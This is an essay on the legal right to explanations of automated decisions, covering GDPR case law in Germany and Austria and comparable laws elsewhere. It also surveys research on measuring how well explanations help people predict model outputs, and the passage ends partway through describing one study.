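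Other German courts have given claimants much less. LG München II (2025), a regional court in Munich, held that a bureau need not explain SCHUFA-style scoring logic unless there has been an automated decision under Article 22, and let the bureau rely on trade secrecy for its algorithm. In OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), a higher regional court said it intended to dismiss the appeal of someone who had only a vague suspicion that a score had cost them a tenancy. The judges noted that another tenant might have offered more rent, and added that Article 15(1)(h) does not require a bureau to reveal every step or its algorithms. The CJEU agrees that a company need not reveal these, but expects it to explain the result in some other way. The Bamberg judges did not discuss the CJEU's 2025 judgment.

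Austrian authorities initially pushed for more disclosure. In September 2025, after a complaint about scoring for an energy contract, the Austrian Data Protection Authority (2025) gave the credit bureau four weeks to provide a full, transparent and understandable account. It also barred the bureau from scoring the complainant for automated decisions without his consent.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court then narrowed the right in two rulings on 11 June 2026. In one, a consumer wanted the statistical values a bureau had used to calculate his score. He argued that they were his personal data because the bureau had linked them to his age and place of residence. According to PPC Land, the court accepted that the score was personal data but held that general economic statistics were not, since the same values may apply to many people. It did not decide whether the bureau has to disclose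 them under Article 15(1)(h) as part of the logic, so they could still be claimed on that ground. If a bureau lowers someone's score because people in their district often default, the default rate may not be their personal data, but the bureau can hardly explain the score without mentioning the effect of their address.

The other ruling, Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), concerned a mail-order company that had looked up a customer's score in April 2019. A lower court had found that a poor score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by instalments or invoice, and it upheld the order to explain the logic. The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside because the lower court had established only that such a decision was possible, not that anyone had actually made one about this customer.

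People have to show that the score decided the matter before they can learn how the bureau produced it, but the lender may be the only one who knows whether it did. Bayreuth's presumption eases this problem by making the bureau produce evidence. The Bamberg judges expressly refused to require that, reasoning that a bureau can't see how its customers make their decisions.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had been more demanding of companies in three rulings on 4 April 2023 about drivers for the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. It ordered the platforms to tell drivers the main criteria behind various automated decisions and the role those criteria played, so that drivers could check whether the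 processing was correct and lawful. It also rejected broad claims of trade secrecy. The CJEU's judgment puts less emphasis on this kind of checking. A driver accused of fraud would probably find a list of the suspicious trips more useful than a statement that a lower fraud score would have kept the account open.

### Duties in other laws

Other laws differ in when they apply and in what they require the decision-maker to explain.

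| Law | When it applies | What the person can get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with serious effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Doubtful until 2 December 2027 |
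| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks | National rules due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and a way to contest it | In force since 5 February 2026 |
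| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit or takes similar adverse action | The specific principal reasons | In force |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Automated technology materially influences an important decision that goes against someone | A plain-language account of the decision and the technology's role | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR misses because a human made them. If a manager rejects a job applicant on the basis of a high-risk system's ranking, the applicant can ask about the ranking's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for this group of high-risk systems, including the rules that classify them, to 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, which began to apply on 2 August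 2026. Someone who invokes it now would have to argue that a system can count as high-risk before the rules for classifying it apply.

Borrowers in the EU have a clearer right under the new Consumer Credit Directive. It applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment involved automated processing, so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve the result. The borrower can ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the credit decision. Germany's parliament passed its implementing act in April 2026. The act also adds a provision on scoring to the country's data protection law (Noerr, *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed*, 2026). It takes effect on 20 November 2026, according to iff (2026), a German institute for financial services, so there has been little time to test it in court. Under the directive,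 someone like the claimant in Bayreuth could avoid having to argue about whether the score was decisive, because her claim would be against the lender.

The UK's Article 22C requires companies to give people information about significant automated decisions and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. It does not mention the logic or reasons behind those decisions. A separate right of access still covers the logic. British courts may consider the CJEU's 2025 judgment but do not have to follow it.

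American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit whether or not they use software, and the applicant doesn't have to prove that a score was decisive. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors it considered. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. A lender that uses a scoring system can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. The two methods may put different reasons first.

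These notices can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had moved too recently. For A, a notice listing income and length of employment might satisfy the law. It would name both causes of the refusal but not how much more income A needed.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, warned in circulars from 2022 and 2023 that a lender could not use a complex algorithm as an excuse for vague reasons, or tick the nearest box on a sample form when the real reason was something else. It withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons under the Act and Regulation B, but the circulars were the regulator's clearest statement of what that means for machine learning.

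### Two American due-process cases

When an American government body makes the decision, the affected person may also rely on the Constitution, which forbids states to take liberty or property without due process. The two best-known cases on scoring software had different outcomes.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the school district scored teachers by comparing their students' test results with a model's predictions, and used low scores as grounds for dismissal. A private company ran the model and kept its formulas secret, even from the district. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores from the information available. The district accepted that scores could be wrong, but said it would not promptly correct one because recalculating it could change other teachers' scores. A federal judge found that teachers had no meaningful way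 to ensure that their scores were correct and allowed their procedural claim to go to trial. The parties then settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned a Wisconsin judge who sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing a report that rated him as high risk. The report came from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and the program's owner would not reveal how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that he therefore could not challenge the score's accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records behind the score, and that the score had not determined the sentence. But it required future reports to warn judges about the secret weighting and other limitations.

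Loomis could check the data that went into the program, but correct data do not prove that the program calculated the score correctly or weighted each factor sensibly. The Houston judge considered this a serious problem because teachers could lose their jobs over the scores, whereas Loomis's sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the report. Neither ruling depended on whether the person could understand an explanation. The Houston teachers wanted enough information to repeat the calculation, much as the expert in CK's case had recommended, and a concise statement in plain language would not have given them that.

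### What legal experts thought of machine-made explanations

Software can now produce explanations of individual decisions, including counterfactuals of the kind the CJEU described. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in EU data protection law whether such explanations would satisfy the GDPR. They approached about thirty people, received nine usable questionnaires and interviewed six experts. Participants played a bank's internal legal adviser. The imaginary bank used a model trained on real German credit data to predict risk, and refused anyone whose risk score reached 0.5.

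The experts saw explanations from four techniques:

- Global SHAP charts how much each factor matters across all applicants.
- Local SHAP divides one applicant's score among the factors. If the average predicted risk is 0.30 and the applicant's is 0.62, the contributions add up to 0.32, perhaps 0.20 for low savings, 0.18 for the size of the loan and minus 0.06 for a steady job.
- DiCE gives several versions of the applicant's details that would have produced a different result.
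- LORE gives a rule that led to the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

Everyone assessed the global chart and two of the other three explanations, once for an applicant the model had correctly classed as high risk and once for an applicant it had classed wrongly. Whether the model had classed the applicant correctly had no noticeable effect on their answers.

The experts liked the global chart least. It contained nothing about the applicant, and one person said it was impossible to build a coherent argument from it. Another suspected it wrongly implied that customers could improve their chances by moving money from a savings account to a current account. The experts split evenly on whether a customer could use local SHAP to contest the decision. Only four people saw LORE, and their opinions ranged from calling it "hardly helpful" to finding it clearer than the others.

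DiCE came closest to what paragraph 62 describes, and a small majority of the experts thought it would help a customer contest the refusal. But most thought it was unclear for an average consumer and unsuitable for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert thought it would please customers, because it told them how to improve their creditworthiness before reapplying, but said it did not help assess the risk of discrimination. This supports the worry about letting a company choose its own counterfactual, because a customer can follow the advice successfully and never find out that the bank treated them unlawfully.

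Because the study had so few participants, State and colleagues do not claim that its results represent legal opinion in general. The study used an imaginary bank and included no customers. The lawyers estimated what an average consumer would understand and rated their own understanding on a scale. Nobody asked them to predict the model's decision on another application, so the study can't show whether those ratings were accurate.

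The experts interviewed generally favoured combining charts with plain text. Two of them argued strongly that the bank should add a justification to its account of how the model reached the result. One complained that most of the explanations lacked "the lines of argumentation that you would want to make as a person". Another lawyer cared more about an efficient procedure than about whether anyone could understand the rules. Similarly, a questionnaire respondent said of local SHAP that customers can contest a decision even if they don't understand the explanation.

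## How predictive understanding is defined and measured

The lawyers who assessed the imaginary bank's explanations rated their own understanding. Experiments on predictive understanding instead give people a task with right and wrong answers. The score depends heavily on which cases the experimenter chooses and what they show the reader.

### From a definition to two tasks

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argued that typical examples rarely give people a good picture of complex data. It introduced a method that also picks out cases the typical examples fail to represent, and tested it in a pilot study with people. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) follows this paper in defining simulatability as a user's ability to "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Later experimenters have mostly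 scored correctness and ignored speed.

A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim described two tasks that could measure this ability: forward simulation and an early version of counterfactual simulation, in which the person had to say what change to the input would produce a different output. They recommended such tasks as a cheaper substitute for trials in real work, such as doctors diagnosing patients, because lay people can do the tasks. They also suggested asking people which of two explanations is better, but that measures preference rather than the ability to predict.

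Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the two tasks as separate tests and, as far as they knew, were the first to measure the counterfactual one. They also changed that task, because asking people to invent edits was hard to do on a large scale. The original version might ask what would have to change for applicant A to get the loan, which has several right answers. Their version would ask whether A would get it with six years in the job. This has only one right answer, so it is easier to mark, and later researchers have generally used this version.

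### One experiment, phase by phase

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. To compare five kinds of explanation, the researchers randomly assigned each student to one kind and one model. One of the five was LIME, which lists and weights the features that counted most for or against an output.

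The forward test had four phases:

1. **Learning.** The student studied 16 examples, each with the correct answer and the model's output but no explanation.
2. **Prediction without explanations.** The student predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs and could not look back at the examples.
3. **Learning with explanations.** The student returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
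4. **Prediction after explanations.** The student predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again, still without looking back.

The score was the student's accuracy in the last phase minus their accuracy in the second. Hase and Bansal attributed any improvement to the explanations, because those were the only thing they had added. But the students had also studied the examples twice and answered the same questions twice, so practice could have helped. A group that repeated every phase without explanations would have shown how much practice helped. The test also relied on memory, and some students said they had trouble retaining what they had learned.

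The counterfactual test needed no learning phase. Students saw an input, the correct answer, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's output on the edited version. They then repeated the items with an explanation of the original output. For example, the model had classed "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited review replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny moment". LIME had listed "funny" and "moment" as the important positive words, so a student could infer, correctly, that the output would stay positive.

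Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied counterfactual simulation to self-explanations, which are language models' own accounts of why they gave an answer. They asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly was hard to find there too, but when asked, it said no.

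### Calculating the gain

The simulatability gain is the difference an explanation makes to accuracy:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a reader predicts 80 of 100 outputs correctly without explanations and 86 with them. The gain is 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. This is a net figure, so the reader may have corrected six mistakes, or corrected ten and made four new ones.

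A reader who starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points, while one who starts at 50% can gain 50. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

In the example, this is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A value of 1 means the reader predicts every output correctly with the explanations, 0 means no net benefit, and a negative value means the explanations made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues used language models as readers, but the formula works equally well for people.

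| Correct without explanations, of 100 | Correct with explanations | Gain in points | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 80 | 86 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 98 | 99 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 98 | 97 | −1 | −0.50 |

The last two rows show a weakness that Mayne and colleagues acknowledge. When readers already predict almost everything, one or two answers can swing the normalized gain from strongly positive to strongly negative. The gain is undefined for a reader who starts at 100%. Reporting both accuracies along with the normalized gain is safer.

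These calculations require predictions that can be marked right or wrong. If the model writes a news summary, even a reader who understands the model perfectly is unlikely to predict the summary's exact words. Chen and colleagues suggested mixing the model's real output with invented ones and asking the reader to pick out the real one. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, have since proposed a general way to extend the test to written output, using news summaries and medical suggestions.

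### Choices that affect the result

#### The baseline

Chen and colleagues measured what they called precision, the share of follow-up questions on which the reader's inference matched the model's answer. For yes/no questions it was about 80%. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, they made the models defend answers they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. But the readers always had the explanation, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how much it helped. They might have done nearly as well knowing only the model's original answer.

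People can sometimes predict the model's next answer from its original answer alone. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that many participants predicted the model would give the same answer again, which worked well when the follow-up question differed little from the original. A fair baseline therefore gives the reader everything except the explanation.

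Experimenters also have to decide whether readers may decline to answer. Chen and colleagues excluded questions when the explanation did not let the reader infer an answer, while Hase and Bansal required a prediction every time. If an explanation settles 10 of 100 yes/no cases, a reader who gets those ten right and guesses the rest would have 100% precision on the ten but only about 55% accuracy overall. Because precision leaves out the unsettled cases, Chen and colleagues also measured generality, which is higher when the questions an explanation settles are more varied. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" would settle more varied questions than a statement about Muslims and pork.

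#### Explanations that give away the answer

In forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim described it, the reader may get an explanation of the output they have to predict. LIME, for instance, comes with the model's predicted probability, which usually reveals the output. Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining only the learning examples, and Poché and colleagues likewise show no explanations while the reader makes the final predictions. Counterfactual simulation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A's lender said that an income of 30,000 would have changed the result, so asking whether A would get the loan with that income would test only whether the reader had read the lender's explanation.

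*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tests written explanations of the same output the reader has to predict, so it adjusts the score for explanations that give that output away. In one example, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The model chose "exhaustion", and the explanation was that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted. A reader could work out the model's choice from that sentence without seeing the question.

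Their method requires three predictions for each item, based on the input alone, the explanation alone, and both together. An item counts as leaking if the prediction from the explanation alone is correct. The researchers calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking items, then take the plain average of the two:

leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ × (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items)

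Here is how the reader who improved from 80 to 86 might look after this adjustment:

| Items | Number | Correct from the input alone | Correct with the explanation too | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 64 | 72 | 10 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 16 | 14 | −10 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 86 | 6 |

The adjusted score is zero because the explanations helped when they gave away the output but did harm when the reader had to reason from them. Hase and colleagues do not think that leaking the output makes an explanation bad, since they estimated that human explanations leaked it in about 85% of cases in one dataset and 97% in another. Such high rates also make the adjusted score fragile, because when 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of the score.

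#### Which inputs to change, and how

Mayne and colleagues criticize earlier researchers for changing only one thing at a time. In the credit model, for example, if an experimenter changes only A's income, any figure from 30,000 upwards leads to approval, so a reader who has learned "income of at least 30,000" predicts every case correctly. But if the income rises to 31,000 and debt rises to 45% of it, the model still refuses the loan. The reader can predict that refusal only if they also know about the debt condition.

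Larger edits can produce inputs that nobody would encounter in practice. In Hase and Bansal's test, software changed a description of a film from "rich with human events" to "vibrant with devoid events". Hase and Bansal defended including such inputs because the model still has to handle them. Mayne and colleagues took both the original and the changed version from real records, such as those of two heart patients whose descriptions differ in at most two features. This keeps the cases realistic, but it can miss the unusual inputs that an overseer may worry about most.

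The type of edit can affect the result. Hong and Roth changed yes/no questions in seven ways and asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers. Without explanations, the volunteers were right 82% of the time when the edit replaced a word such as "all" with "some", but only 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption behind the question. Explanations changed accuracy by −2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the type of edit. With 100 questions of each type, that is a difference of only a few answers, so it doesn't establish which edits are best. But an experimenter who used only one type could have concluded either that explanations help or that they do slight harm. Chen and colleagues think that a model's users and developers should decide which changes matter to them.

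#### Right and wrong outputs

A reader who knows the subject can often predict an accurate model's output by answering the question themselves. Hase and Bansal's income model was right about 83% of the time, so a reader who always knew the true answer could score about 83% without knowing anything about the model. To prevent this, they used equal numbers of correct positives, wrong positives, correct negatives and wrong negatives. Always giving the true answer then scores 50%, as does always predicting "positive". In the counterfactual test, the edited input had a 50% chance of receiving the same output as the original, so repeating the original output would also score about 50%.

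Balancing the cases makes it easier to tell what readers know about the model, but the score no longer shows how often they would be right in everyday use. If the income model is right 83% of the time in everyday use, readers who assume it is right will be correct much more often there than in the test.

#### The reader's own knowledge

Chen and colleagues had a language model write follow-up questions modeled on examples. In one example, a model says that a bee hummingbird could not balance a scale with a single pea on it, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. A bill weighs about 1 gram, so the expected prediction is yes.

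Mayne and colleagues object that this mainly tests the reader's and the model's knowledge of dollar bills. If the model wrongly puts the bill's weight at 5 grams, it will answer no. That answer would be consistent with its explanation, since it would still be comparing weights, but the reader's prediction would count as wrong. Chen and colleagues had noticed the general problem, but checking the model's knowledge for every question would take too long. They instead told readers to follow the explanation wherever it applied, even if it was false, and to fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge. In a case like this, the experimenter could avoid the problem by stating the bill's weight in the question.

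### What separates prediction from related ideas

Predicting a model's answers is different from doing its task well. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a model answers that Asian black bears can use chopsticks because omnivores can. A reader who understands this model should predict that it will also answer yes for pigs, although the correct answer is no. Hong and Roth likewise told their volunteers to predict the model's answer rather than give their own.

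Faithfulness is harder to separate from prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish more clearly between the qualities they want in an explanation, and focused on faithfulness. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a complete list of the numbers that make up the model. The list is faithful because it accurately describes what produced an output, but hardly anyone could use it to predict the next one.

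Mayne and colleagues nevertheless use prediction as a test of faithfulness. They reason that a faithful explanation should reveal the model's criteria and so help an observer predict its outputs on similar inputs. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (2026) gives a practical reason for this test: researchers usually don't know the true causes of a model's behaviour, so they can't check an explanation against them.

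A high score is good evidence of faithfulness only if the changed inputs include cases in which the stated reason and its likely rivals lead to different predictions. For the branch whose applicants all happened to fail both routes, the lender could blame the branch itself. That explanation would be false but would still predict every refusal there. If the experimenter moved the same applications to another branch, the model would still refuse them, but the explanation would no longer predict the refusals.

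People can also feel that they understand a model without being able to predict it. Hong and Roth's volunteers rated their confidence at 3.21 out of 5 without explanations and 4.38 with them, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For film reviews, Hase and Bansal estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. This range doesn't rule out a modest connection, but it is no reason to replace a test with ratings.

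Chen and colleagues measured plausibility, meaning how factually correct and logical people found an explanation. Its correlation with precision was only about 0.01. Inconsistent ratings can't fully explain the low correlation, because different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.39. Hase and colleagues found a possible reason why ratings mislead. People gave higher ratings to explanations that gave away the model's answer, and whether an explanation did so predicted its rating better than whether it had improved anyone's predictions.

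Predictive understanding also differs from trust. Lipton points out that "trust" can mean confidence that a model performs well, a feeling of ease, or willingness to hand over control. Predictive understanding can reduce all three. For example, someone who knows that the credit model ignores savings can correctly predict that it will refuse a wealthy retiree with a small income, and may trust it less for that reason.

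Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, studied whether people trust a system when they should. Their system answered questions that required several steps, such as naming the mother of the businessman who co-founded a company. Some participants also saw how it answered the simpler questions of who the businessman was and who his mother was. All participants judged whether the system would get the main question right, and the researchers chose 50 questions it got right and 50 it got wrong. Xie and colleagues call this a simulatability experiment, but participants only had to predict whether the answer would be right, which a person can do without knowing what wrong answer the system would give.

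### Two difficult cases for the definition

Suppose the credit model refuses 90% of applicants. A clerk who knows only this figure can predict "refused" every time and be right 90% of the time, but will never identify an applicant whom the model will approve. On a test with equal numbers of approvals and refusals, the clerk would score 50%. If predictive understanding is just the ability to say in advance what the system will output, the clerk's 90% accuracy seems to show a great deal of it.

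The simulatability gain helps only partly here, because it measures what an explanation adds rather than what a person knows. If the clerk reads an explanation and keeps predicting "refused", the gain is correctly zero. But it would also be zero for an engineer who already knew all four conditions. Accuracy on a balanced test is a better measure of a person's knowledge. The clerk's knowledge is still useful, for instance to a manager estimating how many complaints to expect.

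In the other difficult case, the lender gives a clerk a long list of arithmetic steps for running the model by hand, with numbers in place of the factors' names. The clerk follows the steps for each applicant and predicts every output correctly. This meets Lipton's strict requirement for simulatability, provided it doesn't take too long. But the clerk can't say whether income, debt or something else led to a refusal. Lipton covers this with a separate property, decomposability, which requires every input, number and step to have an intuitive meaning.

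Hase and Bansal say that being able to predict a model indicates that a person understands why it produces its outputs, but this clerk can predict the model without that understanding. Kim and colleagues' requirement of efficiency would exclude the clerk if each calculation took a week, but not if it took a minute. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual task would be harder for the clerk, who would have to find a change that turned a refusal into an approval. With enough patience, the clerk could still do that by trial and error.

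The definition should still count the clerk as having predictive understanding, because the clerk can foresee what the model will do. But the clerk could not write A an adequate refusal letter. The letter would contain a correct calculation but no reason A could recognize, much like the bare formula the CJEU considered insufficient.

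## What people could predict in the experiments

Between about 2018 and 2021, researchers ran several large experiments on how well people can predict a model. The models priced apartments or sorted photographs and reviews, and they are now outdated and far simpler than today's language models. The experiments still provide much of the evidence about human readers, because the recent studies of language models described below involved far fewer people.

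### Models that people can see in full

A reader who can see every step of a small model ought to be able to predict it. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested this with 1,000 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each person worked through three models by hand:

- a decision tree, which is a chart of yes/no questions that ends in an answer;
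- a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a yes or a no;
- a small neural network, which does similar sums in several layers.

The inputs were meaningless numbers labelled with letters, so subject knowledge could not help. For the logistic regression and the neural network, participants filled in a worksheet. They then saw the same input with one number changed and had to give the model's new answer without a new worksheet. Someone guessing would get each question right half the time and both right a quarter of the time.

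| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

These figures cover the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried to answer correctly. The 54% for the neural network was not reliably better than guessing, although the network had only three units in its middle layer and some people spent more than half an hour on it. So the clerk who runs a model by hand without mistakes is an idealization. People also made more mistakes on decision trees that took more steps. But in six earlier experiments with 900 people in total, which Slack and colleagues cite, more complicated rules slowed readers down without clearly making them less accurate.

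The scores partly reflect participants' arithmetic skill and patience, and some participants may not have understood the worksheets. The question about the changed input is more informative. People answered it much faster, which suggests that they reasoned from their earlier work instead of repeating it.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) chose a more familiar subject, apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side. They ran four experiments with 3,800 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants used a model with either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and only some people in each group could see the formula. For ordinary apartments, both models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so only the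 presentation differed.

In the first two experiments, participants practised on ten apartments and then predicted the model's price for twelve more. People who saw the two-feature formula came closest. They had little to remember, since the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw the eight-feature formula were further off than people who saw no formula. The pattern was the same when the researchers cut the prices to a tenth to make them more typical of the United States. These predictions came from 1,596 people. The remaining participants either had no model or took part in experiments that measured other things.

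This result is a reason for caution about SCHUFA's new credit score, which has twelve criteria with published points, because publishing a formula does not guarantee that people can use it. Consumers do have an easier task than pricing a series of apartments, since they can take their time and add up only their own points.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

The apartment experiments measured how well participants could predict the model and how well they could judge it, which are different skills. After seeing the model's price, participants estimated the apartment's actual sale price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because the model added a lot for each bathroom and did not account for how few bedrooms there were.

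In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected the inflated price less than people who could not. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned there would be a model. When they later revised their estimates, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

The researchers considered two reasons for this. The formula may have distracted people, so that they overlooked the apartment's odd layout. People may also have held on to a number they already had in mind. In the first two experiments, those who could see the formula had just predicted the model's high price, often accurately. Those who couldn't see it apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they predicted a lower price, which was wrong about the model but gave them a more sensible figure to start from.

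The fourth experiment, with 800 people, did not ask them to predict the model. People who could see the formula still did worse on two apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms, so their own earlier predictions can't be the whole explanation. When a message warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, the difference was no longer significant. This supports the idea that the formula distracted people from the apartment. The researchers knew in advance which apartments needed a warning, but a working system would have to detect them itself.

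For ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model estimated prices better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's price. People who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people who used the hidden eight-feature model, although in the first experiment they reported a quarter of a point more confidence in it on a five-point scale.

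The finding about mistakes concerns one kind of error in one pricing model, so it does not establish that hiding a formula generally makes people more alert. But it shows that the way a model is presented can make it easier to predict without making its errors easier to catch, and catching errors is a large part of an overseer's job.

### Partial explanations of larger models

Most neural networks are too large for anyone to read, so researchers give people partial explanations instead. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds in their tests with undergraduates, which produced 2,166 predictions. Besides LIME's list of weighted features, students saw one of the following:

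- a rule that is usually enough to produce the same output;
- the most similar case the model knows;
- a series of edits that eventually changes the output;
- a combination of all four.

LIME raised students' accuracy by about 11 points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20) on the model that predicted income from personal records, where they averaged 71% without explanations. On film reviews, no explanation clearly helped, and the estimated changes ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4. Showing the most similar known case raised accuracy by about 10 points in the counterfactual tests but not in the forward tests. Hase and Bansal suggest that such explanations may help only when people can look at them next to the input.

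These were the only two statistically significant results among twenty overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one at the usual 5% threshold. The evidence that LIME helped with the personal records is therefore encouraging but not strong.

Students gave the combined explanation some of the highest ratings, but it did not clearly improve their predictions. Ratings also did not track accuracy on the personal records, where a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and 5.3 points. The result for film reviews was about as inconclusive.

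A correct explanation can be useless for prediction. In one test item, the model had classed a review calling a film "bittersweet" as positive, and the rule-based explanation gave that word as the condition. When the edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", the model's output changed to negative. The rule no longer applied, so it gave students no basis for a prediction. After students had seen the various explanations, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct. The same problem can arise with the invented credit model. Applicants who are told that they got a loan because their income and debts met the conditions can't tell what would happen if their income fell, because they might still qualify by the job route.

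In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) studied heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. They gathered data from 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers and analysed results from about 240 people for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on seven new images without heatmaps. Separate groups studied with and without heatmaps, so practice affected all the groups alike.

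The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds for two popular ways of making heatmaps, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM.

| Task | No heatmap | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 74% | 82% |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 85% | 83% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 56% | 54% |

The husky model had learned to look at the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. A heatmap that highlights the snow shows this almost immediately. On the leaf task, heatmaps could highlight veins and edges that most people would not have thought to examine, although Grad-CAM's gain was not statistically significant. On the fox task, none of the six kinds of heatmap tested helped.

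Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows which areas of an image influenced the model's output, but not which features in those areas mattered. If the heatmap highlights the ears on both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know which ear shape counts as which fox. Consistent with this, they found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted areas looked more alike in the two classes. The explanation is plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

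They also ruled out a simpler explanation for the successes, that any colourful picture makes people pay more attention. One group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model, and these brought no clear benefit.

The researchers also scored the heatmaps for faithfulness by removing the highlighted pixels and measuring how much the model's score fell. A larger fall means the heatmap picked out pixels the model used. More faithful heatmaps were not more useful to people, and some of the most faithful were among the least useful. An automatic score of this kind is no substitute for testing whether a heatmap helps people.

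In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people more help but got a more discouraging result. They recruited 173 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether a model would class a hotel review as genuine or fake, and paid them a bonus for each correct prediction. People get only about 60% right when they judge for themselves whether reviews are fake, so the workers had little knowledge of their own to rely on. During training, the workers could edit a review and watch the model's output change as they typed. On average, they tried more than 200 versions in 90 minutes.

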